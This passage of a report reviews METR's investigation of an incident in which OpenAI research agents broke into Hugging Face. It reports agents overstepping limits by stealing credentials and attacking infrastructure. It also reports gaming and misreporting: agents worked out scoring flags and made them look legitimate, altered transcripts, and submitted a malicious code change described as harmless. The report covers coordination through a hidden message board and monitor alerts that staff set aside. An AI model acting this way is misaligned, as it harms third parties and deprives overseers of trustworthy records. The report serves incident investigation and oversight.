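where tₐ and tᵦ are the times the agent saw. If entry 100 shows 10:00 and entry 140 shows 10:20, the method places entry 110 at 10:05. This treats every entry as equally long, so one slow command can make the estimate wrong.

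The investigators tested the method by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbors. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. But sightings tend to cluster, so most hidden times had close neighbors. Where sightings were sparse, estimates could be far off, the worst by about nine hours.

The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Their times for the ten actions that were sightings were accurate to within seconds, and their estimates for the ten between sightings were accurate to within a few minutes. This is a useful check because the exact times came from a separate source, but ten estimates is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all estimates were off by more than a few minutes, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of all ten being this accurate.

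The timeline is therefore reliable enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack around noon on July 11, but not to show which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart.

### Who wrote and who read each message

Messages can often show the order of events when the estimated times are inconclusive. The investigators traced messages back to the tool calls that wrote them and forward to the agents that read them.

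GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this work. It went through each transcript in sections and picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, with a short explanation of each. The investigators then matched the messages written with the messages read. This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board contained, probably in part because some were messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

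Investigators could use the links to follow an idea from one agent to the next. On July 9, an agent asked on the board for Hugging Face credentials. Another agent found some the next day and posted them. Early on July 11, the second agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, and a third reproduced the method and posted it. A fourth then dropped its own project and set up a place on the board to organize the attack. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

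Sol also scored each message from 1 to 5 by how much the agent that read it changed what it was doing. These scores helped the investigators find the messages worth reading, but they are a model's judgment of influence. An agent that joined the attack after reading a post might have joined without it, as nearly all the others did.

### How much the transcripts covered

Tracing also gave the best estimate of what was missing. The investigators took a new random sample of 100 messages from July 7 to 13 and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that wrote the message but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset of that agent's computer had erased part of it. The search could not match the remaining message to any agent.

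METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of it. For a sample of 100, the Wilson interval is about 95 to nearly 100 percent for the first figure and 86 to 97 percent for the second. Both conclusions are reasonable, though the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over". A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, is that 3 to 4 percent of the activity was lost to them.

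A sample drawn from the board can't reveal agents that never used it. Some agents also exchanged files and messages elsewhere, though the investigators' searches suggest this was a small part of the total. The copy of the board dates from July 20, the day after agents gained enough access to make deleting entries feasible, so hashes stored elsewhere beforehand would have helped investigators check for deletions. Agents also altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, and the investigators can't rule out changes they missed.

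### AI readers and their mistakes

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 3 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 90 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so AI agents did most of the reading.

The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, mostly for Sol. In each of 12 sweeps through the full set, Sol looked for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people, and listed the relevant entries, each with an explanation and a rating. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

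The AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which three to six were real. Rare behavior is hard to count this way because a few false alarms can outnumber the true cases. The sweeps also missed some things, including some of the altered transcripts.

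Sol was also too generous to the agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, and it suggested that Sol might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

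Sol, which the investigators used for their analysis, had also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. They found no sign of deception in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed it. The investigators describe using only OpenAI's models. A sensible check would be to give a sample of the transcripts to another company's model and compare the two accounts. Safety filters also hindered the investigators, as they had Hugging Face, until OpenAI provided a version of Sol without cybersecurity filters. An organization that expects to investigate attacks should arrange access to such a model in advance.

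### Why the agents attacked

Sol also read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and noted every reason they gave. The most common were these:

| Reason in the agent's text | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to the scorer | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Credentials or shared computers | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |

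Sol classified the scoring as the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or other runs as the main reason for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They mistakenly concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have just submitted the flags. The investigators told Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) that the agents instead spent nearly all their effort making the flags look legitimate.

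This account is more convincing than Hugging Face's, because agents that already had the flags had less reason to steal solutions. Hugging Face could not tell from the actions it recovered what the agents already knew. But most agents gave both reasons, and a worked solution might also have shown them a method that would pass the check they imagined.

To test this explanation, an investigator could restart agents from just before they joined the attack and tell half of them that only the flag counted. If their belief about the scorer drove the attack, far fewer of that half should join. The investigators couldn't run this test because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either. Their account of the agents' motives therefore relies on the agents' text, which can leave out what influenced them.

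Under the agreed scope, the investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It covers a longer period, from the first file that agents wrote to the package server in April to the response in late July. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their limits. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. Reviews of past reasoning text showed that such behavior became more common during training that contributed to the research model. Training is therefore a plausible cause, but OpenAI doesn't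 describe any experiment that removed those rewards and trained the model again.

OpenAI also has better figures on the impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in its internal tests, and this 22 percent accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The link is strong, but it doesn't show how much of the discussion was due to the tasks themselves and how much to the time agents spent on them. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were also more likely to use the board.

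One of its experiments tested agents with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. With this setup, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the setup matters, but it doesn't show whether the harness or the instructions made the difference, or what the agents in the July run would have done with the same setup.

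OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This kind of claim is easier to test because a team can run the monitor on stored transcripts without restarting any agent. It is less certain that staff would have acted on the alert. On June 27, a security tool had flagged earlier activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

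The two accounts differ on two further points. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions, while METR considers the scoring a more important motive. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, but the investigators found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but neither organization explains the discrepancy.

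### How independent the investigation was

The Indian Express criticized OpenAI for dictating the terms, limiting the investigation to one week and allowing the researchers in for only a few days. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and gave feedback on emphasis and tone. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so other passages appear only as paraphrases that readers can't check against the original.

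The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment apart from the credits. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outside investigators. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

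The third visit largely resolves the objection that OpenAI chose the evidence, at least for the week of the attack, but not the objection about scope. Some findings still depend on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical happened between June 26 and July 6. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, and they saw no messages from those ten days because OpenAI had replaced the package server. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, so a later investigation may be able to recover the messages.

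### What METR had proposed

In July, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents. As described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would record every serious case of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions and examine the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them. The investigators at OpenAI had only part of the access that METR considers necessary for a full one:

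| Proposed access | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | Sol only, which they used to read transcripts |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. Both kinds may be needed often, since by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. On September 30, METR's president testified to the US Senate about the attack, similar risks across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate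 on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

Investigators would learn the most about the July attack from access to the research model, because they could then test explanations of the agents' motives. OpenAI moved the model to restricted storage, so access remains possible in principle. The timestamps on the board's entries would help investigators reconstruct what an agent could have read at a given moment. They would also need a sealed copy of the package server and a stand-in for Hugging Face, so that the restarted agents could not attack anyone.
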